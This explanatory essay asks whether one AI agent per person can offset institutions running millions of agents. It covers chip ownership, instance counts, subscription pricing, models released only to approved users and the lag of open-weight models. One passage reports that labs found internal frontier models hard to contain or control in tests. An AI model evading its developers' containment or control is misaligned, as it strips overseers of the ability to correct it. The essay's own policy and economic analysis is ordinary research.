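# Compute Asymmetry: Can One AI Agent per Person Balance Institutions Running Millions?

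## The case for an agent for everyone, and the objection from compute

Compute asymmetry is the difference in how much computing capacity two parties can give the AI systems acting for them. It matters in a debate about who will hold power once AI systems do much of the searching, bargaining, litigating and lobbying that people do now. Some writers hope that a loyal AI agent for every person would keep power widely spread, perhaps more widely than today. Others object that companies and governments will have agents too, and will run far more of them on far more hardware. Power would then depend on how much hardware people own, no matter how many of them have an agent.

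### Agents, instances and compute

In this debate, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps on someone's behalf, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. The person or institution it acts for is its principal. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on markets full of such agents, defines them similarly, as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act for human principals. A personal agent acts for a single individual.

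Most agents are built around a language model, which needs computing capacity, or compute, at two stages. The developer uses training compute once, to produce the model. Each later use of the model takes inference compute, which providers usually meter in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few firms can do it. Inference is many orders of magnitude cheaper, as *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) points out. But its cost can grow with the difficulty of the task, and customers often get better reasoning or faster answers if they pay more.

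After a single training run, whoever has the hardware can run one copy of the model or a million. Each running copy is called an instance. Unlike a lawyer, a model can attend two hearings at the same hour if somebody pays for a second instance.

Rented housing is a good example because landlords already use AI chatbots to manage their dealings with tenants, as Bisaha (2026) reported for American public radio in *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*. EliseAI, a New York company, sells landlords software that handles lease renewals, late rent and phone calls. The company claims that landlords use its software for one in six apartment units in the United States, according to the trade publication RENX in *Less than half of multifamily operators have integrated AI into operations* (2026).

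Suppose a tenant facing a steep rent increase hands the renewal letter to a personal agent. The agent reads the lease, looks up rents nearby, finds the emails about three weeks without heating, and writes a counter-offer. The landlord owns 20,000 flats and runs an instance for each one. Both sides may well be renting the same model, so the difference is how much inference each one buys. Say the tenant spends one dollar and the landlord spends ten dollars per flat. The compute ratio in this negotiation, meaning the landlord's compute divided by the tenant's, is ten. The landlord's total bill is $200,000, but nearly all of that goes to negotiations with other tenants.

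The total still matters because the landlord can shift money to the one dispute that would set a precedent for the whole building, where the ratio might reach the thousands. The landlord can also work out once which arguments make tenants back down, and then use them 20,000 times.

### What the advocates hope for

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Seb Krier, presents the most ambitious version of the hope. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining took little money or effort, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal and would not need a regulator. In practice, bargaining is difficult and expensive because the people affected have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them, so societies fall back on blunt general rules.

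Krier thinks that personal agents could remove most of that expense. In one of his examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent announces a high price for diesel trucks, and a truck's agent instantly works out whether to pay the family and their neighbours or take another route. Another example is the part of the essay most relevant to the balance between individuals and institutions. A factory proposes to raise its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition and name a single collective price. Each resident alone has almost no bargaining power, and nobody has the months it would take to organise without agents.

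Who has to pay whom depends on whether polluters start with a right to pollute or other people start with a right to clean air. Krier leaves that choice to democratic politics, and he grants that a poor farmer who needs cash might sell such a right cheaply. On questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would have agents carry equal votes regardless of wealth. He would also keep a lean state to enforce contracts and ban the sale of things nobody should be able to buy.

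Krier's answer on inequality is that the price of help will collapse. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies, and he compares agents to phones, where a billionaire's is no better than anyone else's. If gaps remained, governments or charities could fund a basic agent for poor users, much as they fund public defenders, or give them vouchers or an allowance of compute. In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, a later conversation with the economists Benzell and Fradkin, he expected people to end up better off than if there were no bargaining agents at all, and he guessed that the returns to a better model would diminish. He said he did not know this empirically, and he knew of a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which people with the stronger model had got better deals.

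Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, make a different case for personal agents, based on loyalty. They argue that, by default, the companies that already dominate search, shopping and social media will supply everyone's agents, and that these "platform agents" will watch their users more closely, steer their purchases and make it harder to leave. Their alternative is an "agent advocate", which the user controls and which has no competing obligation to a platform. Such an agent could compare sellers, carry a user's data from one service to another, and take on some of the tedious work of organising users against a platform.

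Kapoor and his co-authors ask for open technical standards, competition rules that stop platforms from shutting such agents out, and broad public access to compute and to models that platforms do not own. They particularly favor open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware, because a company that rents out a closed model can later withdraw access. They expected that good agents would not run on people's own devices for some time, so affordable compute would matter as much as the models. They also saw the danger of an arms race and suggested, among other things, that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of the same capability level. That might work when one person sells another a bicycle, but a tenant who needs somewhere to live can hardly insist on it with a landlord.

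Since then agents have become good enough to make the proposal practical. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), Kolt and Lazar again among them, argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that the main obstacle is now permission, because websites can block agents that users have authorised. They expect that agents would give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, consultants, brokers and personal assistants. Agents would also challenge unfair charges, spot grievances that many users share and coordinate complaints, which could shift the balance of power between individuals and the firms that set the terms of online life.

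Loyalty and open access are hard to secure, but the objection from compute applies even if everyone has both, because a perfectly loyal agent can still lose to an institution with more compute.

### Why institutions might gain more

Jan Kulveit (2025) makes the objection in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, though with some sympathy for the idea of personal agents. He co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, the worry that people lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles, and that paper recommends AI delegates for individuals. He asks readers to imagine, purely for illustration, that individuals hold 60 percent of the agency in the world, corporations 20 percent and states 20 percent. He then supposes that every individual gets an AI representative and asks whether corporations and states get them too.

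Kulveit finds it strange to hope that the public will have agents while the best-funded organisations in the world, including the companies that build the models, go without. Anyone who expects this has to explain how it would happen. If those organisations have agents too, the agents will differ in strength. Every citizen may have some minimum, but a principal who spends more on computation will have a far more powerful representative.

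One objection is that this imbalance already exists. Anyone who sues a large company faces a better legal team, and liberal societies have survived that. Kulveit replies that both sides currently think with human brains. The company can hire excellent people, but where its thinking is limited to what its best person can do, one human is competing against another, and the outsider sometimes wins. Money cannot buy a human brain a hundred times better than the plaintiff's, but it might buy an AI with close to that advantage. Kulveit expects a cheap small model to lose to a later, larger one running on as much inference as a corporation is willing to pay for.

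He adds that brains suit people better than they suit companies. A human brain runs one person rather well. A company has to spread its thinking over many heads, so information gets lost and decisions wait in a queue. Moving to AI would relieve companies of a handicap that individuals never had. (He also expects an institution's agents to coordinate more easily than those of many separate people.)

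The argument is weakest in its step from unequal computation to unequal outcomes. Kulveit himself calls this step a bet, and notes that nobody has a proper theory of how differences in cognitive power change the bargains that parties reach. His research group tried to study the question by having AIs negotiate with each other, then cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. The comparison with lawyers may also understate how unequal lawsuits already are. Many depend on stamina and the volume of documents, and the richer side already wins those by having more people to do the work. A cheap agent that reads every page could leave an individual better placed in those cases than today, even against a stronger machine.

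Kulveit hopes that personal agents help at the margin, and he would rather people had them than live in a world where only corporations and states were properly represented. He is comparing against that world, whereas Krier's claim that people end up better off compares against the time before anyone had an agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenant's rent would rise by $50 a month if neither side had an agent, by $100 if only the landlord had one, and by $70 if both did. Getting an agent would save the tenant $30 a month, but the tenant would still pay $20 a month more than if neither side had one. This result is consistent with Kulveit's view. For Krier to be right, the increase with two agents would have to be below $50, because the agents found a deal that the humans would have missed.

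Kulveit thinks that besides agents, individuals need something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens, with institutions built to preserve their ability to act. Such a state would have to do more than enforce contracts, the role Krier gives government. The remedy is awkward because Kulveit counts states among the bodies whose agents would outmatch everyone else's.

### Availability, quality and quantity

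Sharp and colleagues divide "stronger" into availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether someone has a working agent. Quality is what a single agent can do, which includes its reasoning, speed, reliability, access to tools and databases, and disposition (an aggressive streak may help in haggling but hurt in customer service). Quantity is how many agents a principal can deploy at once.

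Gaps in the number and quality of agents can compound. A firm with many excellent agents can divide a large problem among them and have each part done well, so its lead over a person with one mediocre agent is much wider than either gap alone would give it. Two people with identical agents may also get quite different results, depending on their skill. Sharp and colleagues see these gaps as different from earlier digital divides, which were mostly about tools that help a person work. An agent does the work itself, so its owner can delegate at any scale, and it interacts directly with other people's agents.

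Krier's phone comparison covers the quality of a single agent but not the number of agents, where institutions have the most obvious lead. Money does not buy a better phone, and it may eventually not buy a better agent, but a company can put a thousand employees on a thousand ordinary phones. Sharp and colleagues allow that if extra performance brings smaller and smaller benefits on most tasks while inference keeps getting cheaper, "good enough" agents could reach nearly everyone even as the best ones stay ahead. They leave open whether gaps between agents deserve a stricter standard than the gaps in legal and financial advice that societies already tolerate.

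### Five premises

Most of the material for the objection comes from Kulveit and from Sharp and colleagues, though neither text sets it out step by step. The objection has five premises and depends on all of them.

1. Institutions command far more compute than individuals, and often better models. This would be false if individuals, alone or by pooling, could draw on comparable amounts. It would also fail in practice if institutions had to spread their compute so thinly over millions of dealings that the ratio in each stayed close to one. The claim about models would fail if the public could use every frontier model, meaning the most capable in existence at a given time, on the same terms as the companies and governments that have them.

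2. More compute buys more effective action. The evidence against this would be agents that stop improving after modest spending on a task, together with extra instances that add next to nothing. Krier's guess about diminishing returns amounts to a guess that this premise breaks down at some fairly ordinary level of spending.

3. The outcomes at stake depend on relative effectiveness. Filling in a benefit claim correctly takes absolute capability, which is how well an agent does a task that no opponent is resisting. Two applicants bidding for the same flat are in a positional contest, where the result depends on how the two sides compare. If most of what people need is like the benefit claim, then a tenant needs a good agent and can ignore how good the landlord's is. Even in a real contest, compute may count for little. The contest exponent is a number that expresses how strongly a compute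 ratio turns into a chance of winning, and at zero compute makes no difference. Exponents near zero in the contests people care about would sink the objection.

4. The weaker side has no offsetting cost advantage in defence. Suppose that spotting an unlawful clause in a lease takes a cent's worth of tokens, while devising one that slips past a careful reader takes a thousand dollars' worth. A landlord with a thousand times the tenant's compute would then gain very little from it. To refute the premise, someone would have to show that defence stays cheap as the attacker's budget grows, and in the kinds of dispute that ordinary people actually have.

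5. Advantages in many contests add up to power that votes, law and competition do not check. A landlord that gains $20 a month on every renewal has taken a good deal of money from its tenants. They can still vote for a rent law, go to court together or move to a rival's building. The premise is wrong if such checks hold up even when institutions turn their agents on voters, judges and competitors. It is right if the winnings from one contest pay for the next and wear the checks down along the way. The other four premises could all be true without it, and the result would be a world of worse bargains for individuals in which power was no more concentrated than it is now.

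## Who owns the world's AI compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The first premise would plainly be true if it were only about ownership. But all of these companies except Meta rent chips to outsiders, and a tenant's personal agent may well run on a chip one of them owns. The compute ratio in a dispute therefore also depends on who uses the chips and how much they can pay.

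### How to count chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips each maker has sold from the maker's revenue and estimated chip prices, then divides them among buyers using company statements and analysts' reports. Since a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, it converts everything into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used data-centre chip from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. Another chip counts as 2.3 H100s if its peak rate of 8-bit operations, a kind of fast, low-precision arithmetic, is 2.3 times as high.

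By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Fewer were running, because a chip can wait months for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation.

Epoch AI also estimates the electrical power of individual data centres from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment. In late November 2026, it listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest AI data centre, with 1,246 megawatts for its computing hardware and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. These figures are rough. According to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about four in five of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking also changes quickly. Earlier that month, Colossus 2 was second, at 946 megawatts, behind an Amazon site in Indiana.

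Total AI compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it grew 2.6 times in a year when measured in 8-bit operations, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times. The second figure comes from an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. Both matter a great deal when an agent works through a long file, so newer chips have increased the capacity to run agents more than they have increased raw arithmetic.

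### Companies, laboratories and countries

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. Another quarter or so belongs to smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave, to SpaceXAI and Tesla, and to many other buyers for which Epoch has no full breakdown.

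That remainder includes governments. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, the newsletter Superintelligence's summary of an earlier Epoch study, put private companies' share of compute at 80 percent, which would leave at most a fifth for governments, universities and other public bodies. But a state could use more compute than it owns. It can rent compute like anyone else, and it may be able to order companies on its territory to hand over capacity, which no individual can do.

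The split between countries depends on whether one counts compute by owner or by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, so a personal agent in Brazil or Kenya will often run on hardware abroad. The 5 percent figure for Chinese ownership leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate would raise China's ownership share to about 8 percent.

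Most of the laboratories that build the strongest models are not the companies that own the most chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-equipped American laboratories had available in December 2025, including compute they did not own.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
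| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

Together that makes about 6 million, or between 40 and 50 percent of the chips that were running. Some of the others ran open-weight models or image generators, and many were used to select posts and advertisements for social media feeds. OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining share. Epoch AI calculates that if the two started at 20 percent and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would use about 80 percent within five years. Epoch offers this as an illustration, and it would probably require the chip industry to keep expanding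 faster than the wider economy could easily finance.

### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

These totals exclude people's own phones and computers. As a rough estimate, suppose the world has 5 billion smartphones and 1.5 billion laptops and desktops in use, each averaging 5 trillion 8-bit operations a second. (The best phones do several times that, but most phones are old or cheap.) Suppose there are also 200 million gaming graphics cards, each averaging 100 trillion. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion, so the phones would equal 12.5 million H100s, the laptops and desktops almost 4 million, and the gaming cards 10 million.

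The sum is about 26 million, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. It could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but measured by operations alone, the public may already own about as much AI compute as the industry does.

A model has to fit into a device's memory to run at a useful speed, and phones and most gaming cards have too little memory for a large model. Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model from China, has a trillion parameters and takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* A typical phone has about 8 gigabytes, some of which its apps need, and most gaming cards have little more.

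Phones are also limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. To write each token, a chip must read the parts of the model it is using. A data centre can share each read among many users. Epoch calculates that a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips running Kimi K2.6 gets more efficient until it is serving about 870 people at once, if their requests are fairly short. A phone does all this reading for only one person, and its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. All the world's phones together can probably move more data per second than all the world's AI chips, but nearly all of that bandwidth goes to reads that a data centre would have shared.

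A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, so an agent drawing 5 watts would drain it in three hours, and the phone would probably get hot and slow down before then. Home devices also sit idle for most of the day, while AI data centres draw 60 to 80 percent of their full power on average.

If we exclude phones and ordinary computers and assume that gaming cards could work on AI for four hours a day, the 26 million falls to about 1.7 million, roughly what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. This estimate doesn't adjust for the gaming cards' small memories. It also doesn't show how much of the hardware people could usefully combine, since a model split across many homes has to send data over the internet.

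### From chips to instances

*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a benchmark that can convert raw capacity into a number of instances. The benchmark replays recorded sessions in which AI agents fixed problems in real software projects, and adds more simultaneous sessions until the hardware can no longer keep up. These demanding sessions run up to 200 turns, with an average of 27,000 input tokens per request. Each session behaves as a separate instance, although many share one copy of the model's parameters in memory.

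NVIDIA reports that one of its GB300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, can sustain 57.5 agents at 30 tokens (about 20 words) a second each. NVIDIA is describing its own product, but Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, ran and verified the configurations that vendors submitted.

Colossus 2 has the compute of 1.475 million H100s. Epoch's chip counts imply that a GB300 is worth about 2.4 H100s, so if the whole site consisted of GB300s, it would have about 615,000 of them. At 57.5 agents per chip, they could run about 35 million agents at once.

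A good home computer with one of the best gaming cards has 32 gigabytes of memory on the card, which can read 1,800 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek V4 Pro is far too large for it, so the home computer can't run even one instance and there is no ratio to calculate for that model. It can run a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which takes up 15 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. If each session needs another 3.5 gigabytes to keep track of what it has read so far, four sessions bring the total to 29 gigabytes, which just fits. The card has to read all 29 gigabytes to give each session one more token, which it could do 62 times a second in theory and perhaps 30 times in practice. So the home computer runs four instances of the smaller model at the same speed as the data centre's instances.

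The data centre runs 35 million instances and the home computer runs four, a ratio of about 9 million. Measured in 8-bit operations, the ratio is about 3.5 million, since the gaming card is equivalent to roughly 0.4 H100s. The 9 million figure understates the data centre's advantage in one way, because the home computer's four instances run a much weaker model.

The number of instances a site can run depends most on the choice of chip. NVIDIA's older H200 runs only 1.4 agents in the same test, so a site of equal raw capacity built from H200s would run 2 million instances rather than 35 million. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test itself and thinks careful tuning might improve the result. Task length matters about as much. In Epoch's calculations for Kimi K2.6, the world's newest NVIDIA chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending mostly on how much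 text each request includes. The error in Epoch's estimate of the site itself is small by comparison.

NVIDIA also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt, but that benchmark counts only the power that the chips and their memory draw. The site's 1,246-megawatt figure also covers the rest of the servers, so multiplying the two gives 76 million instances, about twice the correct number.

The same method works for a laboratory such as OpenAI, which in 2025 used about half its compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. Half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents could run about 20 million agents at the GB300 rate, or a little over 1 million at the H200 rate. OpenAI's mix of chips lay between the two, and its models may well be larger than DeepSeek's. If all of its roughly one billion users had wanted an agent at the same moment, there would have been one for every 50 users at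 best, and perhaps one for every 800.

### Renting instead of owning

For most purposes, neither individuals nor institutions need to own this hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's most powerful AI companies, own very little of what they use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI, now called SpaceXAI, for up to $15 billion a year.

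The landlord with 20,000 flats would also rent chips. Running one instance for every flat at once would take about 350 GB300 chips, or five racks, which the landlord could rent for an afternoon. The tenant can buy tokens from the same cloud company, probably at a similar price unless the landlord gets a volume discount, so Google's share of the world's chips hardly affects their negotiation.

Budgets matter much more, and they are very unequal. Epoch AI cites reports that some software engineers at Apple may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Over a month of working days, that is about $6,300, or 315 times the price of a $20 monthly subscription, though subscriptions often include more use than the same money would buy by the token. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Most were text the models read, and Epoch estimates that the models wrote about a million tokens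 a day for each employee.

Dividing the newest NVIDIA chips in place at the end of 2025 equally among everyone on earth would not have given each person an agent that worked around the clock. Epoch calculates that these chips, about 40 percent of the world's compute, could generate between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month per person. At 30 tokens a second, that would run a personal agent for somewhere between an hour and a half a month and two hours a day. The lower end is more realistic because agents tend to work with long documents and histories.

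Ownership matters more when chips are scarce. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand are growing about tenfold. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak times. During a shortage, an owner can keep chips for its own use and a large company can sign a contract for years of supply, but a person on a monthly subscription can do neither. Epoch thinks everyday users may still be fine, because small models are improving so fast that they soon match today's largest ones.

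A home computer protects its owner from rationing and price rises. But it can run four instances now and will still run only about four next year unless models become more efficient, while the capacity to run agents in data centres grew 4.6 times in the past year.

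## Who may use the strongest models

In the rent dispute described earlier, the tenant and the landlord rented the same model and differed only in how much they ran it. But according to the first premise, institutions often have better models too. An individual might be unable to use the best model because it costs too much, its developer offers it only to approved organisations, or the developer keeps it for its own staff. People who want to run a model on their own hardware can only use open-weight models, which lag behind the best closed ones.

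### Prices and usage limits

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is one of the strongest models the public can rent. The table combines Anthropic's published limits for each plan with prices from IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025) and, for the Team plan, AI Toolbox.

| Plan | Monthly price | Access to Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | None |
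| Pro | $20 | Only with extra usage credits |
| Max | $100 | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Ultra | $200 | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Team | $25 for a standard seat | Premium seats only, up to half of the weekly limit |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Included |

Max allows five times as much use per week as Pro, and Ultra ten times. Max and higher plans also get priority when traffic is high, so shortages affect Free and Pro users first. OpenAI introduced new price tiers of its own in September 2026. *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) linked them to the cost of running always-on assistants.

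A person can also pay by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. Rereading recently processed text costs $0.20 per million. Suppose the tenant's agent reads 60,000 tokens of lease, emails and rental listings, rereads them 20 times and writes 10,000 tokens. The first reading costs 48 cents, the rereading 24 cents and the writing 40 cents, for a total of $1.12.

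So a tenant can afford one of the best public models for a dispute that comes up once a year. The landlord can pay double for a mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster, but speed hardly matters in a negotiation that takes weeks. Privacy may matter more, since Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some business customers can avoid this retention, and Anthropic is preparing a system that will monitor their prompts on the customers' own storage.

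A Pro subscriber who doesn't buy credits gets Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Fable 5.2, and how much worse that is depends on the work. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects, Fable scored 41.3 percent and Opus scored 21.3 percent. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable led by 66.1 to 61.2 percent on one measure, and Opus was slightly ahead on the other. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus for most everyday work. A rent dispute is probably closer to office work than to designing a building in 3D, so the $20 Pro plan may be nearly as good for it as an enterprise contract. People on the free plan get only the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models.

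### What one researcher uses in a day

Prices matter much more to someone who wants agents working all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 21 working days, that comes to $50,400 a month, 2,520 times the price of a $20 subscription and 252 times that of a $200 one. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. At that rate, one researcher would use about $483,000 of AI in a month.

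These ratios overstate the gap in compute, because subscriptions often cost less per token than list prices. If the $20 plan provided $200 worth of tokens at list prices, the first ratio would fall from 2,520 to 252. OpenAI also pays only the running costs of its own models, so it can afford usage that would be very expensive for an outside firm. Most of the work is also research, which isn't done against an opponent. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much compute an institution can put to use than of how badly an individual would lose to it.

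OpenAI's use is also growing very quickly. Mink, in the newsletter The Rundown AI, put the median researcher's use at just over $600 a day in mid-August, so it had quadrupled in at most three months. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimated an even faster recent pace. Use is also growing in departments that have more to do with the public. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Agent use outside the company was lower and more uneven.

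Falling prices help people on small budgets catch up with what institutions do now. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, in about three years $20 would buy work that now costs $50,400, or 2,520 times as much. By then the researchers would presumably be using far more.

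### Models that require approval

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The company considered it so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that Mythos lacks in areas such as cybersecurity. The approved organisations had a model at this level about two months before the public did, and they still have access to stronger hacking abilities.

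The current versions follow the same pattern. Security teams can apply to use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities through a similar scheme. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2. When its safeguards flag a cybersecurity question, most Claude applications pass it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5.

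For the tenant, this barely matters. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks where Anthropic reports both models, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent, so the public version seems to lose very little outside the restricted subjects. A person whose home network has been hacked is worse off, because the agent may have to work with the older model while a company's approved security team uses Mythos. (Whether that leaves people less safe depends on how much defence costs compared with attack.)

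OpenAI also makes specialised cybersecurity models. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, wrote that open models might soon reach the level of GPT-5.5 Cyber and Mythos. OpenAI has since produced GPT-6 Cyber.

### Models that stay inside the company

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

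Neither the landlord nor the tenant can rent a model like this at any price. The advantage belongs to the laboratory and anyone it gives access to. The laboratory could use the model in its own lawsuits and lobbying, or to build the next model sooner. Mink sees a possible competitive advantage even in ordinary early access, since a laboratory can work out how to use a new model before its customers do and has the inference budget to act on what it learns.

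Outsiders can't measure this lead because they can't test the models. The Mythos case suggests that the lead may sometimes last only a few months, but Anthropic meant to release a version of Mythos once the safeguards were good enough. If the companies stopped releasing their best models, the lead could last indefinitely. The premise would then hold very strongly for a handful of AI companies, but not necessarily for institutions in general.

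### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone may download an open-weight model, so these models aren't limited to approved users or the developer's own staff. In the most careful recent measurement, which covers hacking skills, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. In one simulation, the model must complete 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

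AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the long simulation, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by this measure the gap has narrowed. AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open models will match the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later Chinese model was still well behind on cyber exploits.

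Epoch AI uses a broader measure, an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind since January. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months, or 7 points. So the gap in general ability may have grown slightly while the gap in hacking shrank, although a one-month change in the average is small.

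Open models are much cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 for Opus and 28 cents for DeepSeek, at the developers' advertised prices. A tenant who could accept a model five months out of date could therefore use it far more for the same money.

Running the model at home adds a longer delay, because the model has to fit on a gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for one top gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. That estimate is now more than a year old, and Epoch cautioned that the lag in ordinary use may be longer because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks. Osman, who works on AI for personal computers, forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that a card of this kind would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2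 was itself four months behind on AISI's short tasks, so if the forecast holds, a home computer would reach that level nearly two years after the first closed model did.

### Why a fixed lag can mean a growing gap

Counting the lag in months doesn't show how much the leading models improve in that time. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

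Suppose an open model is six months behind the closed one and can handle a task that takes an expert one hour. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 8 months, the closed model can handle 2^(6/8) hours, or about 1.7. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the closed model can handle 2^(6/4.7) hours, or about 2.4. With the same six-month lag, the closed model's lead is then 1.4 hours instead of 0.7. Even at a steady pace, the lead in hours grows over time, because both models' task lengths double and the closed model's is longer to begin with.

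The usual way of measuring a lag also looks backwards, because it takes an open model that exists today and finds the first closed model that was as good. In June 2026, yaroslavvb used this method in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and found a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, matching GPT-5.4. But Claude Fable 5 was already available and scored 60. Nobody could yet measure how long an open model would take to reach 60, and 3.4 months would be a poor guide if progress on open models slowed.

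### The case for restricting access, and the reply

AISI argues for restriction because a company can watch how people use a closed model, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can take those steps for every copy. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI therefore sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses in the months before an open model catches up. Anthropic makes a similar argument about Fable 5.2, which it says people could otherwise use to carry out far-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons.

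The counterargument is that whoever controls access also gains power from it. Sharp and colleagues describe cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions as gatekeepers, which set the rules for who can connect an agent to the systems that make it useful. They also point out that people who rent a model depend on its owner and have little say over updates. Kapoor and his co-authors' worry about withdrawn access is practical, since Anthropic once had to tell customers that Fable 5 was unavailable and that it was working to restore access. AISI accepts that open models have an advantage here, because providers can't change or retire them once people are using them.

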